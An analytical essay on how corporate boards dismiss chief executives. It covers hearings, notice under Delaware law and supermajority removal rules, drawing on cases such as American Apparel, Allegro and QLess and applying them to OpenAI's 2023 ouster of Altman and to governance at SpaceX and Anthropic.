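Claver-Carone (2022), in *Statement by IDB President on the Investigation Report*, complained that nobody had let him review the final report, respond to its conclusions or correct mistakes. He said the bank's ethics rules gave employees, including him, fifteen business days to respond to allegations. In a parting letter to the governors, he said the bank had never formally notified him of the anonymous complaint (Jamaica Observer, *IDB axes chief after ethics probe*). He told Reuters that the bank had not informed him of the governors' vote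 either, and that he would sue for breach of contract (Our Today).

Part of this complaint is weak. Someone who has spent seven hours with investigators knows roughly what the accusation is. The investigators also faulted Claver-Carone for refusing to hand over his work phone, and an executive who withholds evidence has little reason to object when investigators reach a conclusion without it. Claver-Carone said he had cooperated fully "without relinquishing my constitutional rights".

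His objection about the final report is stronger. An interview lets an executive answer questions but not respond to the findings. The central finding was an inference drawn partly from handwriting and partly from his refusal to cooperate. If he had been given the report, he could have hired his own handwriting expert and explained why he had kept the phone. His answers on these points could have mattered, though they might not have changed any votes. Because the governors voted online, he also had no meeting at which to speak to them, although he had asked to discuss the matter with them.

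If Claver-Carone was right about the fifteen days, the bank would have had to wait until about October 10. The US Treasury, speaking for the bank's largest shareholder, said he had created a climate in which people feared retaliation. That was a good reason not to leave him in charge for three more weeks, but it did not justify denying him the report, because the bank could have sought to put him on leave while he answered it.

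### Written allegations and a deadline

A board can instead set out its case in writing and give the executive a short time to reply. American Apparel, a clothing company in Los Angeles, did a version of this in 2014 with its founder and chief executive, Dov Charney.

American Apparel's independent directors hired the law firm Jones Day in mid-March to investigate Dov Charney, the chief executive, according to The Forward's *American Apparel Probe Bares Dov Charney Misconduct*. At a board meeting in New York on June 18, the directors told him to resign or face dismissal for cause. If he resigned, he would get severance worth millions and four years' work as a consultant. Los Angeles Times' *Dov Charney demands American Apparel job back or he’ll sue, says lawyer* (2014) describes a letter from his lawyer, which said the directors gave him this choice at noon and wanted an answer by 4:30, a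 deadline later extended to 9 p.m. He refused to resign, and the other five directors voted unanimously to suspend him.

His contract contained a notice-and-cure clause, so the directors could not dismiss him for cause that day. They gave him a letter, which BuzzFeed News published in full, saying they would dismiss him on July 19 unless he could "fully effect a cure". They accused him of sexually harassing employees, letting a subordinate publish false blog posts about former employees, and using company money for severance packages that protected him personally. The letter was far more specific than anything OpenAI's directors gave Altman. He kept his salary, but the directors cut off his access to the company's computers, premises and employees unless the board gave written permission for an attempt to cure the violations.

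Charney probably could not have cured most of this. He could have repaid his parents' airfares or attended the harassment training he had allegedly refused, but no one can cure past harassment. He could also have used the month to argue that the accusations were false. His lawyer, Patricia Glaser, said that the investigators had never spoken to him and that many of the allegations concerned old events the board had known about for years. She asked for a meeting, but a source told Reuters that the directors did not think one worthwhile at that point, according to Fortune's *Battle between Dov Charney and American Apparel may head to court* (2014). Thirty days' notice was of limited use to him if the directors were unwilling to talk.

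The same-day ultimatum also created a legal problem, because Charney was 45. Zuckerman Spaeder's *…And All He Got Was a Fashionable T-Shirt* explains that when workers aged 40 or over promise not to sue for age discrimination in return for severance, the promise is valid only if they had at least 21 days to consider the offer. A board that wants a quiet settlement therefore has a practical reason not to demand a signature the same day.

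### Paid leave followed by a hearing

Paid leave lets the board suspend the executive's power before the hearing and make the final decision afterward. Leblanc advises boards to appoint an acting chief executive and tell staff not to draw conclusions from the absence. He would let the executive see the relevant records and the investigators' report, question hostile witnesses at least indirectly, and reply in writing and in person. He expects such an inquiry to take sixty to ninety days.

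Charney eventually got something similar because he fought for it. He already owned about 27% of American Apparel. Within ten days of his suspension, he borrowed almost $20 million from the investment firm Standard General and raised his stake to nearly 43% (Bouchard, 2017, *Standard General L.P. v. Charney*). He then tried to call a shareholders' meeting to enlarge the board and elect new directors. The company responded with a plan designed to stop anyone from building a large stake (Bouchard, 2015, *Charney v. American Apparel, Inc*).

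On July 9 the two sides and Standard General settled. Most of the directors, including Charney, agreed to leave the board, and a committee of three would decide whether he could return as chief executive. At least two of the three would be new directors, one of them chosen by Standard General. American Apparel's *Nomination, Standstill and Support Agreement* (2014) set out his hearing in unusual detail:

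- The investigators would interview him, and he could make a statement.
- At least a week before the decision, the committee would meet him and his lawyers, present a summary of the evidence and its preliminary findings, and let them respond.
- He would get a second meeting, with another chance to respond, before the committee decided.
- He would receive his usual salary as a consultant with no authority over staff, and a copy of his company emails on request.

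Charney also had to stay out of the company's computer systems and not try to influence the investigation, while the forensic investigators got unrestricted access to relevant employees and servers. These terms remove most of the reason for secrecy, because by the time Charney saw the evidence, he no longer had the official power to destroy it or punish the people who had supplied it.

The agreement gave the inquiry thirty days unless the committee extended it, but the process took until December. The committee then voted against reinstating Charney, and the new board dismissed him for cause. Allan Mayer, a co-chairman who had also served on the old board, said they had accomplished what they "set out to do last spring", according to Los Angeles Times' *American Apparel fires founder Dov Charney after internal investigation* (2014). An executive who suspected that the board had decided in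 June would have taken the remark as confirmation.

Charney called the investigation a sham. He also alleged that he never received the preliminary hearing or the access to his emails that the agreement had promised. Bouchard recorded this allegation but did not need to decide it. A committee can protect itself against such claims by keeping dated proof of what it gave the executive. The inquiry also did not persuade everyone at the company. Managers wrote to the board urging it to keep Charney even after it had chosen his successor, according to Apparel News' *American Apparel Managers Write Letter Urging Board to Keep Charney On*.

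Leave carries risks that a board should check beforehand. One of American Apparel's loans would go into default if Charney stopped being chief executive, and American Apparel's *Form 8-K* (2014) warned that suspending him might be enough to trigger this. The lender declared a default within weeks, and Standard General had to buy the loan. Leave also gives the executive time to organize opposition, although Charney did this with his own shares and borrowed money, and could have done it just as easily if the board had dismissed him outright.

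### Would a late hearing have worked at OpenAI?

Toner's explanation is a good reason for not warning Altman before the directors were ready to act, but it does not explain why they had to remove him as their first step. On November 16 the four directors had enough votes to remove him. They could have used those votes to put him on paid leave instead, and he would have learned of the plan no earlier than he did. They could then have cut off his access to company systems, given him written allegations that did not identify vulnerable witnesses, and allowed him a week or two to answer.

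Putting Altman on leave would not have cut him off from his allies. He could still have telephoned Microsoft, and employees could have threatened to quit over a suspension as they did over his dismissal. They might have pressed harder if they knew the decision was still open. But they would have been demanding that the board stop an inquiry before it had heard from Altman, which is an awkward demand to make, and Mira Murati could have pointed to the inquiry when her staff asked why she was in charge. On balance, the fear of retaliation justified delaying the hearing but not skipping it, except in an emergency in which even a suspension would be too slow or too weak.

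The four directors would still have had to find someone impartial to hear Altman, since they had all stopped believing what he said. Outside counsel could have questioned him and checked his answers, but the same four would have cast the votes. For the hearing to be more than a formality, they would probably have needed to recruit one or two new directors first, and Altman and Greg Brockman, as members of the board, would have expected a say in that.

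## Who must be told beforehand?

A chief executive has no general right to know that the board plans a dismissal. But many chief executives are also directors, as Sam Altman was at OpenAI, and directors have a right to notice of some board meetings. Unlike an ordinary employee, an executive with a board seat can use that right to challenge a dismissal. Investors, business partners and senior staff have no right to be told beforehand unless a contract gives them one. Otherwise, the board decides whether telling them is prudent.

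### Regular and special meetings

Under Delaware law, the notice a director must get depends on the kind of meeting. Regular meetings follow a schedule that the board or bylaws set in advance, so the company need not notify directors again or tell them what is on the agenda. Special meetings are called as needed, and every director must get notice of them. Delaware courts have treated special meetings held without that notice as unlawful since at least 1915.

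A board can therefore dismiss a chief executive at a regular meeting without putting the subject on the agenda. Eldon Klaassen's lawsuit against Allegro Development tested how much secrecy this allows.

### The plan at Allegro

Klaassen knew for months that his job was at risk, according to the Delaware Supreme Court's opinion in *Klaassen v. Allegro Development, et al* (Jacobs, 2014). In July 2012 Raymond Hood, one of two outside directors, told Klaassen that three votes would be enough to remove him, and Klaassen confirmed this with the company's general counsel. In September Hood and the other outside director, Patrich Simpkins, warned him again. Over dinner, Simpkins told him what he would have to do to stay.

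By mid-October the four other directors had agreed to replace Klaassen at the regular meeting on November 1. They held two more calls to prepare, and the law firm Baker Botts drafted the resolution. They kept the plan from Klaassen because he still had access to the company's intellectual property, bank accounts and employees, and they worried about how he would react. Klaassen suspected that they also wanted to stop him from changing the board first. He could have changed at least part of it, because his shares carried most of the votes. Laster (2013), in *Klaassen v. Allegro Development Corporation*, ruled after the trial that his removal of Simpkins as a director the following June was valid.

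Before the November meeting, Hood emailed Klaassen to ask whether the general counsel could attend to discuss the investors' right to have the company buy back their shares. Klaassen agreed. Hood later admitted that this reason was false and that he wanted the general counsel there to carry out the dismissal. Toward the end of the meeting, the four directors asked Klaassen to leave the room and confirmed their decision. They told the general counsel and the finance chief, then called Klaassen back in and told him. They voted, and he abstained.

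### Void and voidable

Klaassen sued seven months later. He argued that the directors owed him notice of the vote on his job and that they had deceived him.

The notice claim failed because the vote took place at a regular meeting. Klaassen also objected to the directors' earlier calls, which he saw as special meetings held without his knowledge. Jacobs rejected this too, because the directors took no official action until November 1. Directors can therefore discuss a chief executive among themselves, and even agree on a plan, provided they wait for a proper meeting to vote on it.

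The deception claim depended on whether the vote was void or voidable. A void decision never had legal effect, and nothing the executive does afterwards can make it valid. A voidable decision stands unless someone challenges it successfully, and a person can lose the right to challenge it. Jacobs reasoned that a complaint about unfair tactics belongs to equity, the part of the law in which a judge weighs the conduct of both sides, so the false email could at most have made the vote voidable.

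Klaassen had lost his right to challenge the vote because he had acquiesced, meaning he had behaved as if he accepted it. He had helped Hood settle in, negotiated to become a consultant, and announced that he would hold Hood accountable for the company's results. He had also signed a document taking Hood off the audit committee, on which employees could not serve. Klaassen said the consulting talks were a ploy, but the court looked only at what he did. It never decided whether Hood's email would have been bad enough to undo the dismissal if Klaassen had objected promptly.

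Klaassen relied on earlier Chancery rulings that set aside decisions against executives whom fellow directors had not warned. Three of them, *Koch v. Stearn* (1992), *Adlerstein v. Wertheimer* (2002) and *Fogel v. U.S. Energy Systems* (2007), concerned special meetings, so Jacobs did not think they helped Klaassen. In each, the executive could have used a warning to fight back by replacing directors or calling a shareholders' meeting. The Supreme Court overruled these cases only to the extent that they treated an unfair vote as void. It left open whether they were otherwise good law.

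### Tricking a director into a meeting

Jacobs added that Delaware courts "do not approve the use of deception", regardless of the type of meeting. In 2021 the same court applied that principle to deception by a former chief executive.

Alex Bäcker co-founded QLess, a queue-management software company, and ran it until the board dismissed him in June 2019. He kept his board seat, and his father, Ricardo, held another. The new chief executive, Kevin Grauman, was due to join the board at a meeting on November 15, and Alex Bäcker appeared to support this. The day before the meeting, an independent director resigned. Three directors remained: the two Bäckers and Jeff Anderson, who represented an investor. The Bäckers now had a majority, but they needed Anderson to attend for a quorum.

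Bäcker drew up resolutions to dismiss Grauman, restore himself as chief executive and change the quorum rule. He showed them only to his father and to a consultant he planned to put on the board. Meanwhile, he emailed the board and asked Grauman to send out the meeting papers early "so that we may all do our homework". Anderson attended the meeting, and the Bäckers outvoted him.

In *Backer v. Palisades Growth Capital*, Montgomery-Reeves (2021) upheld the trial judge's decision to undo everything the Bäckers had passed. The Bäckers argued that the *Klaassen* ruling protected them because this was a regular meeting. Montgomery-Reeves agreed that directors need not announce the agenda of a regular meeting, but held that they may not trick a colleague into attending one, as the Bäckers had by pretending to support the planned agenda. The trial judge had thought the case against them would be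 weaker if they had only plotted in silence.

That distinction is hard to maintain because directors who plan a dismissal still have to answer the chief executive's routine messages. Bäcker's request about homework would have been innocent if he had meant it. A friendly reply about next month's budget could look like deception once the plan comes out. Directors are safest if they keep such replies short and never give a false reason; Hood gave one when he invited Allegro's general counsel.

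### What an agenda has to reveal

Neither ruling settled what directors must reveal before a special meeting, though the Delaware Supreme Court had come close in *Optimiscorp, et al. v. Waite, et al* (2016). Directors of OptimisCorp had used a special meeting to strip Alan Morelli, the chief executive, of his power to appoint most of the board, and some of them had apparently concealed the plan from him. The court was "uncomfortable" with letting cliques of directors "sandbag a fellow director", and it did not want to encourage "Pearl Harbor-like plans". But Morelli had already won his job back, and the court said the law should develop in a case whose outcome depended on the question.

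A dispute at Altumind, a private company that provides office and IT services, reached the Court of Chancery in 2025. The company had five directors and had gone three years without a board meeting when Bhargava Ghatty, its president and co-chief executive, called one for March 20. His agenda covered financial records, possible unauthorized transactions, and a proposal to promote another director, Alireza Naderi, to chief revenue officer with higher pay.

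A week before the meeting, Naderi accused Ghatty of self-dealing and threatened to file to dissolve the company unless Ghatty sold his shares back to it by the end of the day. The day before the meeting, Naderi said that he and Rajesh Mudili, the other co-chief executive, were too busy to attend. Ghatty offered a video link or a later date, but then went ahead with the meeting with his two allies. The agenda included a promotion for one of the absent directors, but they voted to remove both as officers.

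Will (2025), in *Ghatty v. Mudili*, found that Ghatty had followed the bylaws. They required three days' notice of a special meeting, and he gave weeks. They did not require him to state the meeting's purpose, and they let a majority of directors remove an officer at any time. Will still refused to uphold the removals because the agenda had misled the two men who were removed. It mentioned problems with Mudili's work as treasurer, but a review of someone's performance is very different from a vote to remove them. The notice had to at least indicate that there would be such a vote.

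Ghatty's side argued that notice would have changed nothing, since they would have won three to two anyway. Will answered that fair notice gives a director time to prepare a response, consult a lawyer and try to persuade colleagues. Persuading one colleague is enough to change the result of a three-to-two vote. Joining by video link did not make up for the lack of notice, because a director who doesn't know a meeting's real purpose is still unprepared. Seven months after the vote, Naderi and Mudili still held their posts.

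### The rule, and what it leaves out

A Delaware board need not disclose a planned dismissal beforehand if it votes at a regular meeting, but it may not lie to get the chief executive to attend. If it votes at a special meeting, it must give every director the notice the bylaws require, and the agenda must not hide the vote. Keith Walter, a Delaware lawyer, reads the Altumind ruling to mean that this duty exists to allow informed deliberation, even when the dissenting directors could not have blocked the decision.

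The rule protects only directors, so a chief executive without a board seat cannot rely on it, however badly the board behaves. It applies whether or not the dismissal was deserved. A board that loses on these grounds can usually send out an honest notice and vote again, and Ghatty's three-to-two majority could have done so within days. The directors lose time, and an angry chief executive stays in charge until they vote again.

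An honest notice can be very short. "The board will consider the chief executive's position, including possible removal" would probably be enough, since Will asked for an indication of the vote, not the evidence. An item headed "leadership update" might not be enough.

Even a short notice gives the executive time to act first. In the spring of 2019, one QLess director told Bäcker to resign, and three days later two directors called a special meeting about his future. Bäcker fired the company's president and its corporate secretary, and used his voting power to put his own father on the board in place of a director who wanted him out. This left two directors on each side and one undecided, and the effort to remove him stalled. The board then set up a special committee, whose outside lawyers substantiated many of the employees' complaints, and it dismissed him in June. In *Perlegos v. Atmel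 Corporation*, the chairman of a California chip company acted before the board could meet to remove him, calling a shareholders' meeting to remove the directors who had served on a special committee.

The Delaware Supreme Court considered this danger in the OptimisCorp case and pointed out that shareholders can sue new directors who put the person who appointed them ahead of the company. But a lawsuit takes months, and the old directors have lost control in the meantime. When the chief executive has the votes to change the board, the safest lawful course is to wait for a regular meeting. Altman had no shareholder votes to use against OpenAI's directors, so an official notice would have given him less power than it gave Bäcker. He would have had to rely on persuasion, investors and staff.

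### What did OpenAI's directors owe Altman and Brockman?

Four directors dismissed Altman by signing a document, without telling him or Greg Brockman, who were both still directors. The signatures suggest the four acted by written consent, which replaces a meeting, but it isn't clear whether they also held a formal vote.

Delaware's statute ordinarily lets a board act without a meeting only if every director consents. Partly for this reason, Ghatty's side could not validate its vote with later written resolutions, which the two ousted officers never signed. But the statute lets a corporation without shareholders, as OpenAI's nonprofit parent was, use its charter to set different rules for how its board works.

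OpenAI seems to have had different rules. WIRED reported that its January 2016 bylaws let a majority of directors act without prior notice. According to The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say over Sam Altman*, the bylaws also let a majority add or remove directors. If those bylaws were still in force and the charter supported them, four directors' signatures were enough to act, and nobody owed Altman or Brockman formal notice.

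The bylaws were nearly eight years old, and OpenAI could have amended them. If the charter did not allow majority consent, Altman's lawyers could have argued that a bylaw alone could not override the statute. The four directors would then have needed a meeting, and unless it was regularly scheduled, they would have had to notify all six directors. They might instead have removed Altman and Brockman from the board first and then acted unanimously as the only directors left, but the removal vote would have raised the same question about notice.

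Even if the directors followed their bylaws, that may not have been enough, since Ghatty did too and still lost. The closest precedent for OpenAI is *VGS v. Castiel* (2000), which Klaassen cited, because a majority also acted by written consent. Two of a company's three managers signed a merger that took control away from the third, who was the company's majority owner. The company's agreement let them act without a unanimous vote, but the court held that they had been disloyal in not telling him first. However, he could have removed one of them if he had known, and Altman had no such power. Jacobs later limited the ruling to its own facts.

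Altman never sued over his dismissal, so nobody had to answer these questions for OpenAI. OpenAI's summary of WilmerHale's review does not discuss notice to the two directors. The Delaware Supreme Court has also left several points open:

- Must directors put a removal on the agenda of a special meeting if the bylaws don't require it and they have said nothing misleading? Will thought that fair notice required it, but hers is a trial court's ruling about an agenda that did mislead.
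- When a majority can act by written consent, does fairness oblige it to tell the other directors first? The argument for notice rests on a director's right to deliberate, and a written consent involves no deliberation with the people left out.
- Does a deceived director who stays at the meeting and argues lose the right to complain? The court in *Koch* thought so. The Bäckers raised the point too late, and Montgomery-Reeves did not decide it.
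- Is a vote void, and not just voidable, when directors break a notice rule in their own bylaws? Laster said it was void in his Allegro ruling, and Jacobs neither approved nor rejected this.

Whether the vote is void could matter most to a board in a hurry. If it is, the executive can help the successor settle in, negotiate a consulting contract, and still claim the job months later.

OpenAI's directors could have put Altman on paid leave while they heard his side, but this would not have avoided the notice problem, because a suspension is also a board decision and needs the same valid consent or properly called meeting. A board that wants to be able to suspend its chief executive at short notice should check beforehand that its bylaws allow it.

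### People with no right to notice

Microsoft had put billions of dollars into OpenAI but had no seat on the board, so nobody at Microsoft had a director's right to notice. The BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos* noted that a backer of that size would normally ask for a seat and get one. Axios reported at the time that Microsoft learned of Altman's dismissal about a minute before the public did.

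Investors could not vote out OpenAI's directors, as Fortune pointed out, so the directors may have thought it safe to tell Microsoft last. But Microsoft soon offered jobs to Altman and Brockman, which gave OpenAI's staff somewhere to go if they quit.

There were good reasons not to consult Microsoft before the vote. Satya Nadella, its chief executive, dealt with OpenAI mainly through Altman and might have warned him or pressed the directors to back down. Asking for an investor's opinion also encourages the investor to think it has a veto. These reasons were much weaker once the four directors had signed on Thursday, the day before they announced the dismissal. A leak from Microsoft on Friday morning would have embarrassed the board and given Altman a few extra hours to find allies, but he found plenty over the weekend anyway.

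Timing was only part of the problem, since Nadella testified in 2026 that he never got a clear account of Altman's supposed lack of candor. An hour's warning would have been little use to him without an explanation. If the directors had also explained their reasons, he might still have sided with Altman, on whom Microsoft's investment partly depended, but they would have learned how those reasons sounded to someone whose help they needed.

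US securities rules restrict listed companies from giving important news to selected investors before the public, unless those investors agree to keep it confidential. The board still needs to tell some outsiders early because of what their contracts allow them to do. American Apparel's lender, for example, could declare a default if Dov Charney stopped being chief executive, and a board in that position needs to negotiate with the lender before voting.

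### The successor and the staff

The intended successor has to know before almost anyone else. At Allegro, one of the investors' directors asked Hood, probably in September, whether he would take over, and Hood eventually agreed. By November 1, he had spent weeks considering the job and had taken part in the decision to remove Klaassen. Klaassen could therefore accuse Hood of acting out of ambition when he voted for the removal. A board can reduce this problem by asking a director who wants the job not to vote, if the removal can pass without that director's vote.

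By Brockman's account, Mira Murati learned of the dismissal only the night before the announcement. She had complained about Altman, and the directors may have taken this as a sign that she would support them. But she had wanted him to stay and had asked for a fuller justification, and within days she was demanding his return.

If the directors had asked Murati a week earlier whether she would take the job and defend the decision to her colleagues, she might have refused, or told Altman. The risk of a leak was serious, since the directors had not yet voted and needed all four signatures. But a refusal would have been useful, because they could still have looked for another successor, gathered the justification she wanted, or reconsidered. Instead, they made her interim chief executive first and discovered her doubts in front of the whole company.

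The same approach doesn't work for the whole staff. Several hundred employees can't keep a secret, and asking them beforehand more or less puts the decision to a vote. At most, the board can sound out two or three managers whom others trust, preferably people who have already spoken to the investigators and can be discreet. Ilya Sutskever, who signed the dismissal, had expected employees not to feel strongly either way. A few such conversations might have corrected him, but only if the managers had felt free to speak frankly about their boss.

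Everyone else can be told after the announcement, but they need an explanation soon. OpenAI's employees got a partial one over the weekend, when a company statement told them that the dismissal was not a response to "malfeasance" or to problems with the company's finances or business (Fortune, 2023). The statement ruled out several of the worst explanations but didn't say why the directors had dismissed Altman. It probably helped him more than it helped them, because employees who had feared that he had done something terrible now had the company's word that he hadn't. If the directors had shown their announcement to even one skeptical manager beforehand, that person would probably have asked what Altman had lied about, and they would have had to find an answer before several hundred people asked the same thing.

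## Should removal take more than a simple majority?

Fair notice gives directors who oppose a dismissal time to win over a colleague. A supermajority rule helps them more directly by letting a minority of the board block the removal. A Delaware company can write such a rule into its governing documents. DarrowEverett's *Lessons For Founders From Sam Altman’s Short-Lived OpenAI Ouster* explains that these documents override the default rules.

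### How many votes is two thirds?

On a seven-member board, a two-thirds requirement means five votes for removal, because two thirds of seven is 4.67 and the number rounds up. Any three directors can therefore block it.

| Directors who count | Simple majority | Two thirds | Three quarters | Directors who can block a two-thirds vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
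| 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 7 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| 8 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| 9 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 4 |

On a board of three, four or six, a two-thirds rule changes nothing if every director votes, because a simple majority is already at least two thirds of the votes. When Alex Bäcker and his father outvoted the third director of QLess, they had exactly two thirds. At Altumind, three of five directors wanted to remove two officers, and a two-thirds rule would have required a fourth vote.

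The number also depends on whom the rule counts. Suppose a board has nine seats. One is vacant, one director misses the meeting and another abstains, which leaves six directors voting. A two-thirds rule could then mean any of these:

- If it counts all nine seats, removal takes six votes.
- If it counts the eight directors in office, removal still takes six.
- If it counts the seven directors present, removal takes five.
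- If it counts only the six votes cast, removal takes four.

Under the first two versions, a single vote against removal saves the chief executive. Under the last, two are not enough.

An abstention has the same effect as a vote to keep the chief executive unless the rule counts only votes cast. This can penalize a director who rightly abstains because of a conflict of interest. At Allegro, four of the five directors voted to remove Eldon Klaassen, just enough to meet a requirement of three-quarters of all directors. One of the four was Raymond Hood, who was about to take Klaassen's job. If Hood had abstained, the removal would have failed under that requirement.

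If the rule counts every seat, vacancies help the chief executive in the same way, so one with influence over appointments would gain by leaving seats empty. But counting every seat protects against sudden resignations. The Bäckers had a majority at QLess only because an independent director had resigned the day before. Under a two-thirds rule that counted the empty seat, their two votes would not have been enough.

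### OpenAI's 2025 rule

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company and owns 26% of it, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

OpenAI's new bylaws reportedly require two thirds of the company's non-employee directors to agree before dismissing the chief executive, a change that drew little notice at the time. Previously, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough. The source is Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), an e-commerce newsletter item summarizing court documents from the Musk trial. David Schizer, a law professor whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, provided the analysis in those documents.

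According to the newsletter, Schizer said that Altman would need the support of only two other directors to keep his job. The newsletter reported that the board had eight directors, seven of whom could vote. The non-voting director was probably Zico Kolter, the chair of OpenAI's safety committee, who, as Stokel-Walker notes, serves only on the foundation's board. Whether two other directors would be enough depends on which directors are counted.

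| Who counts | Votes needed to dismiss Altman | Allies he needs to block it |
|---|---|---|
| The six voting directors other than Altman | 4 | 3 |
| All seven voting directors, including Altman | 5 | 2 |
| All eight directors, including Altman | 6 | 2 |

Schizer's figure is correct only if Altman himself counts, but the reported rule excludes employees like him. On that reading, he needs three allies. Two would be enough if another director abstained or missed the vote and the rule counted all six.

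The rule also probably doesn't make Altman much harder to dismiss at the board's present size. With six non-employee directors, a two-thirds vote and a simple majority both require four votes. Under the old arrangement, a majority of an eight-member nonprofit board would have been five, and Altman would have had a vote. If the company added a seventh non-employee director, the new rule would be stricter than a simple majority, requiring five votes instead of four. It could also be stricter at a poorly attended meeting, where a majority of those present might be only three.

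### Can the foundation get round it?

The memorandum that OpenAI signed with California's attorney general lets the foundation appoint and remove every director of the company. So if too few directors will vote to dismiss Altman, the foundation could in principle replace the ones who refuse.

However, Fortune (2026) reported that nearly all of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and a director who has just voted to keep Altman is unlikely to vote for his or her own replacement. The directors who sit only on the foundation's board could still affect the outcome. Besides Kolter, they include Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026 and attends the company's board as a non-voting observer.

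Suppose that three of the company's six non-employee directors want Altman out, one short of the four votes they need. On the foundation's board, Kolter and Christiano could join them to make five. If that board has nine members (the company's seven voting directors plus these two) and decides by simple majority, five votes are enough to replace one of the holdouts on the company's board. The new director could then supply the fourth vote there. Before Christiano joined the foundation's board, the same plan would have produced a four–four tie.

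This would be a slow and conspicuous way to dismiss a chief executive. The foundation would have to find a new director, who would owe the company independent judgment and might want to see the evidence first. If Altman sits on the foundation's board, he would probably get notice of the meeting. The holdouts would call it packing the board, and many employees might agree with them.

Jesse Fried, a law professor interviewed by Fortune, doubts that the new structure changes much. He thinks the directors are "not really constrained any more than the directors were constrained in 2023". He doesn't expect anything drastic from the current directors, who he says were selected by Altman, but he worries more about their successors because the arrangement has to work for decades. His argument assumes that who sits on the board matters more than how many votes the bylaws require, and the arithmetic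 above mostly supports this.

The directors also have powers short of dismissal. OpenAI's safety committee, which belongs to the foundation, can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. If the directors are worried about a product, halting its release may serve them better than voting on Altman's job. That power would not have helped in 2023, when the complaint was about his honesty.

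### Would the rule have changed 2023?

Four of OpenAI's six directors, exactly two thirds, signed Altman's dismissal, so a two-thirds rule would not have stopped them. The 2025 version would have made dismissing him easier, because two of the three non-employee directors could have done it without Ilya Sutskever.

Altman might have kept his job under a rule that counted empty seats. Several directors had left earlier in the year, and, according to a WIRED article reposted by AIPressRoom, the board was one short of the seven members its original bylaws allowed. A two-thirds rule that counted all seven seats would have required five votes to remove him, as would a three-quarters rule that counted only the six filled ones.

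The article adds that the departures had left the board evenly split between executives and outsiders, although Altman had told US senators weeks earlier that most of its members were independent. So Altman's opponents acted when the board was small and recently changed, the situation a supermajority rule is supposed to guard against. Two thirds of the remaining six members was too low a threshold to provide that protection.

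No voting rule for removal would have stopped the employees from revolting or Sutskever from changing his mind. Such a rule also doesn't usually protect a removal after the vote, because rehiring a chief executive normally takes only a simple majority. A supermajority rule can therefore make it harder for a board to dismiss a chief executive than to rehire the same person.

### Chief executives protected by name

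Some companies write a particular person's job into their rules. This often happens when two companies merge as equals and each worries that the other's directors will take over.

When BB&T and SunTrust merged in 2019 to form Truist, they agreed that BB&T's chief executive, Kelly King, would run the combined bank first and that SunTrust's, William Rogers, would succeed him. Removing either man early would require the votes of 75% of the full board. Each bank supplied half the directors, so even if all the directors from one bank voted for removal, they would also have needed half the directors from the other. Under a simple majority, they would have needed only one.

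Shareholders vote for a merger partly because of promises about who will lead the combined company. A clause requiring a 75% board vote to remove the chief executive is meant to prevent surprises like Duke Energy's dismissal of its new chief executive hours after its 2012 merger. These clauses usually lapse after a few years, when the handover is complete, so they are easier to defend than a permanent rule that protects whoever holds the job.

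SpaceX, which absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, went much further. Its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its public offering, describes a charter under which nobody can remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director without the approval of the Class B shareholders. Class B shares carry ten votes each, and Musk holds most of them. *Only Elon Musk Can Fire Elon Musk From SpaceX, Filing Shows*, a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, called his removal "effectively a self-vote".

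SpaceX requires only a bare majority of the Class B votes to remove Musk, not a supermajority, but this rule takes the final decision away from the board. Even if the directors hired independent counsel, gave Musk a full hearing and voted unanimously to dismiss him, he could refuse to go.

Musk would have had great power over the board even without this clause, because the Class B shareholders also elect 51% of the directors and can remove them at any time. The clause protects him against directors who try to remove him before he can replace them, a protection Klaassen did not have at Allegro.

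The filing says that the company's anti-takeover provisions should encourage would-be acquirers to negotiate with SpaceX first. That may justify defences against an outside bidder, but it is a poor reason to protect a chief executive from his own board. The Council of Institutional Investors, an association of American pension funds and other asset owners, wrote to Musk and the directors about the company's governance in *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026). Officials in New York and California objected to SpaceX's terms too. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had also barred anyone owning less than 3% of its shares from suing the directors on its behalf, and put this rule and the removal rule in the same "zone of absurdity". The two rules are worse together than either is alone, because shareholders who cannot dismiss a chief executive have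 more need of the courts.

### Anthropic's two controlling groups

At Anthropic, the AI company that went public in November 2026, an outside body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust appoints four of the seven directors. The founders control a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, including the election of the remaining three directors (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Any four of the seven founders can decide how to vote that share (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If no four agree, its votes follow those of the public shareholders.

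Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists Delaware as the company's home state, and under Delaware's default rule the board, not the shareholders, dismisses officers. Unless Anthropic's charter or bylaws require more than a simple majority, the trust's four directors could dismiss Dario Amodei, the chief executive and one of the founders, if they all agreed. The founders could keep him on the board, but with only three directors of their own they could not restore him to his job.

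A two-thirds rule would reverse that result, because removal would take five of the seven directors and the trust's four would need one of the other three. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) lists those three, as of early October 2026, as Amodei, his sister Daniela (Anthropic's president), and a director elected by investors. If neither sibling voted for removal, the investors' director would have the deciding vote.

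Even under a simple majority rule, a vacancy can protect the chief executive. Loops noted that one of the trust's four seats was empty at the time, so its three directors made up only half of a six-member board. Anthropic's chief executive ordinarily breaks ties, but not when he has a conflict of interest, as he surely would in a vote on his own removal. Barring him from breaking the tie would not help his opponents, because a tied motion fails.

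The trust can also remove the directors it appoints, so if they refused to dismiss a chief executive whom the trustees had lost faith in, the trustees could replace them. At OpenAI, most of the people who could do this are the company's own directors. Anthropic's trustees are a separate group without a financial stake in the company, so they can overrule its directors without voting against themselves. But Kevin Frazier, a law scholar Stokel-Walker interviewed, called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" and pointed out that the founders had helped select the first trustees.

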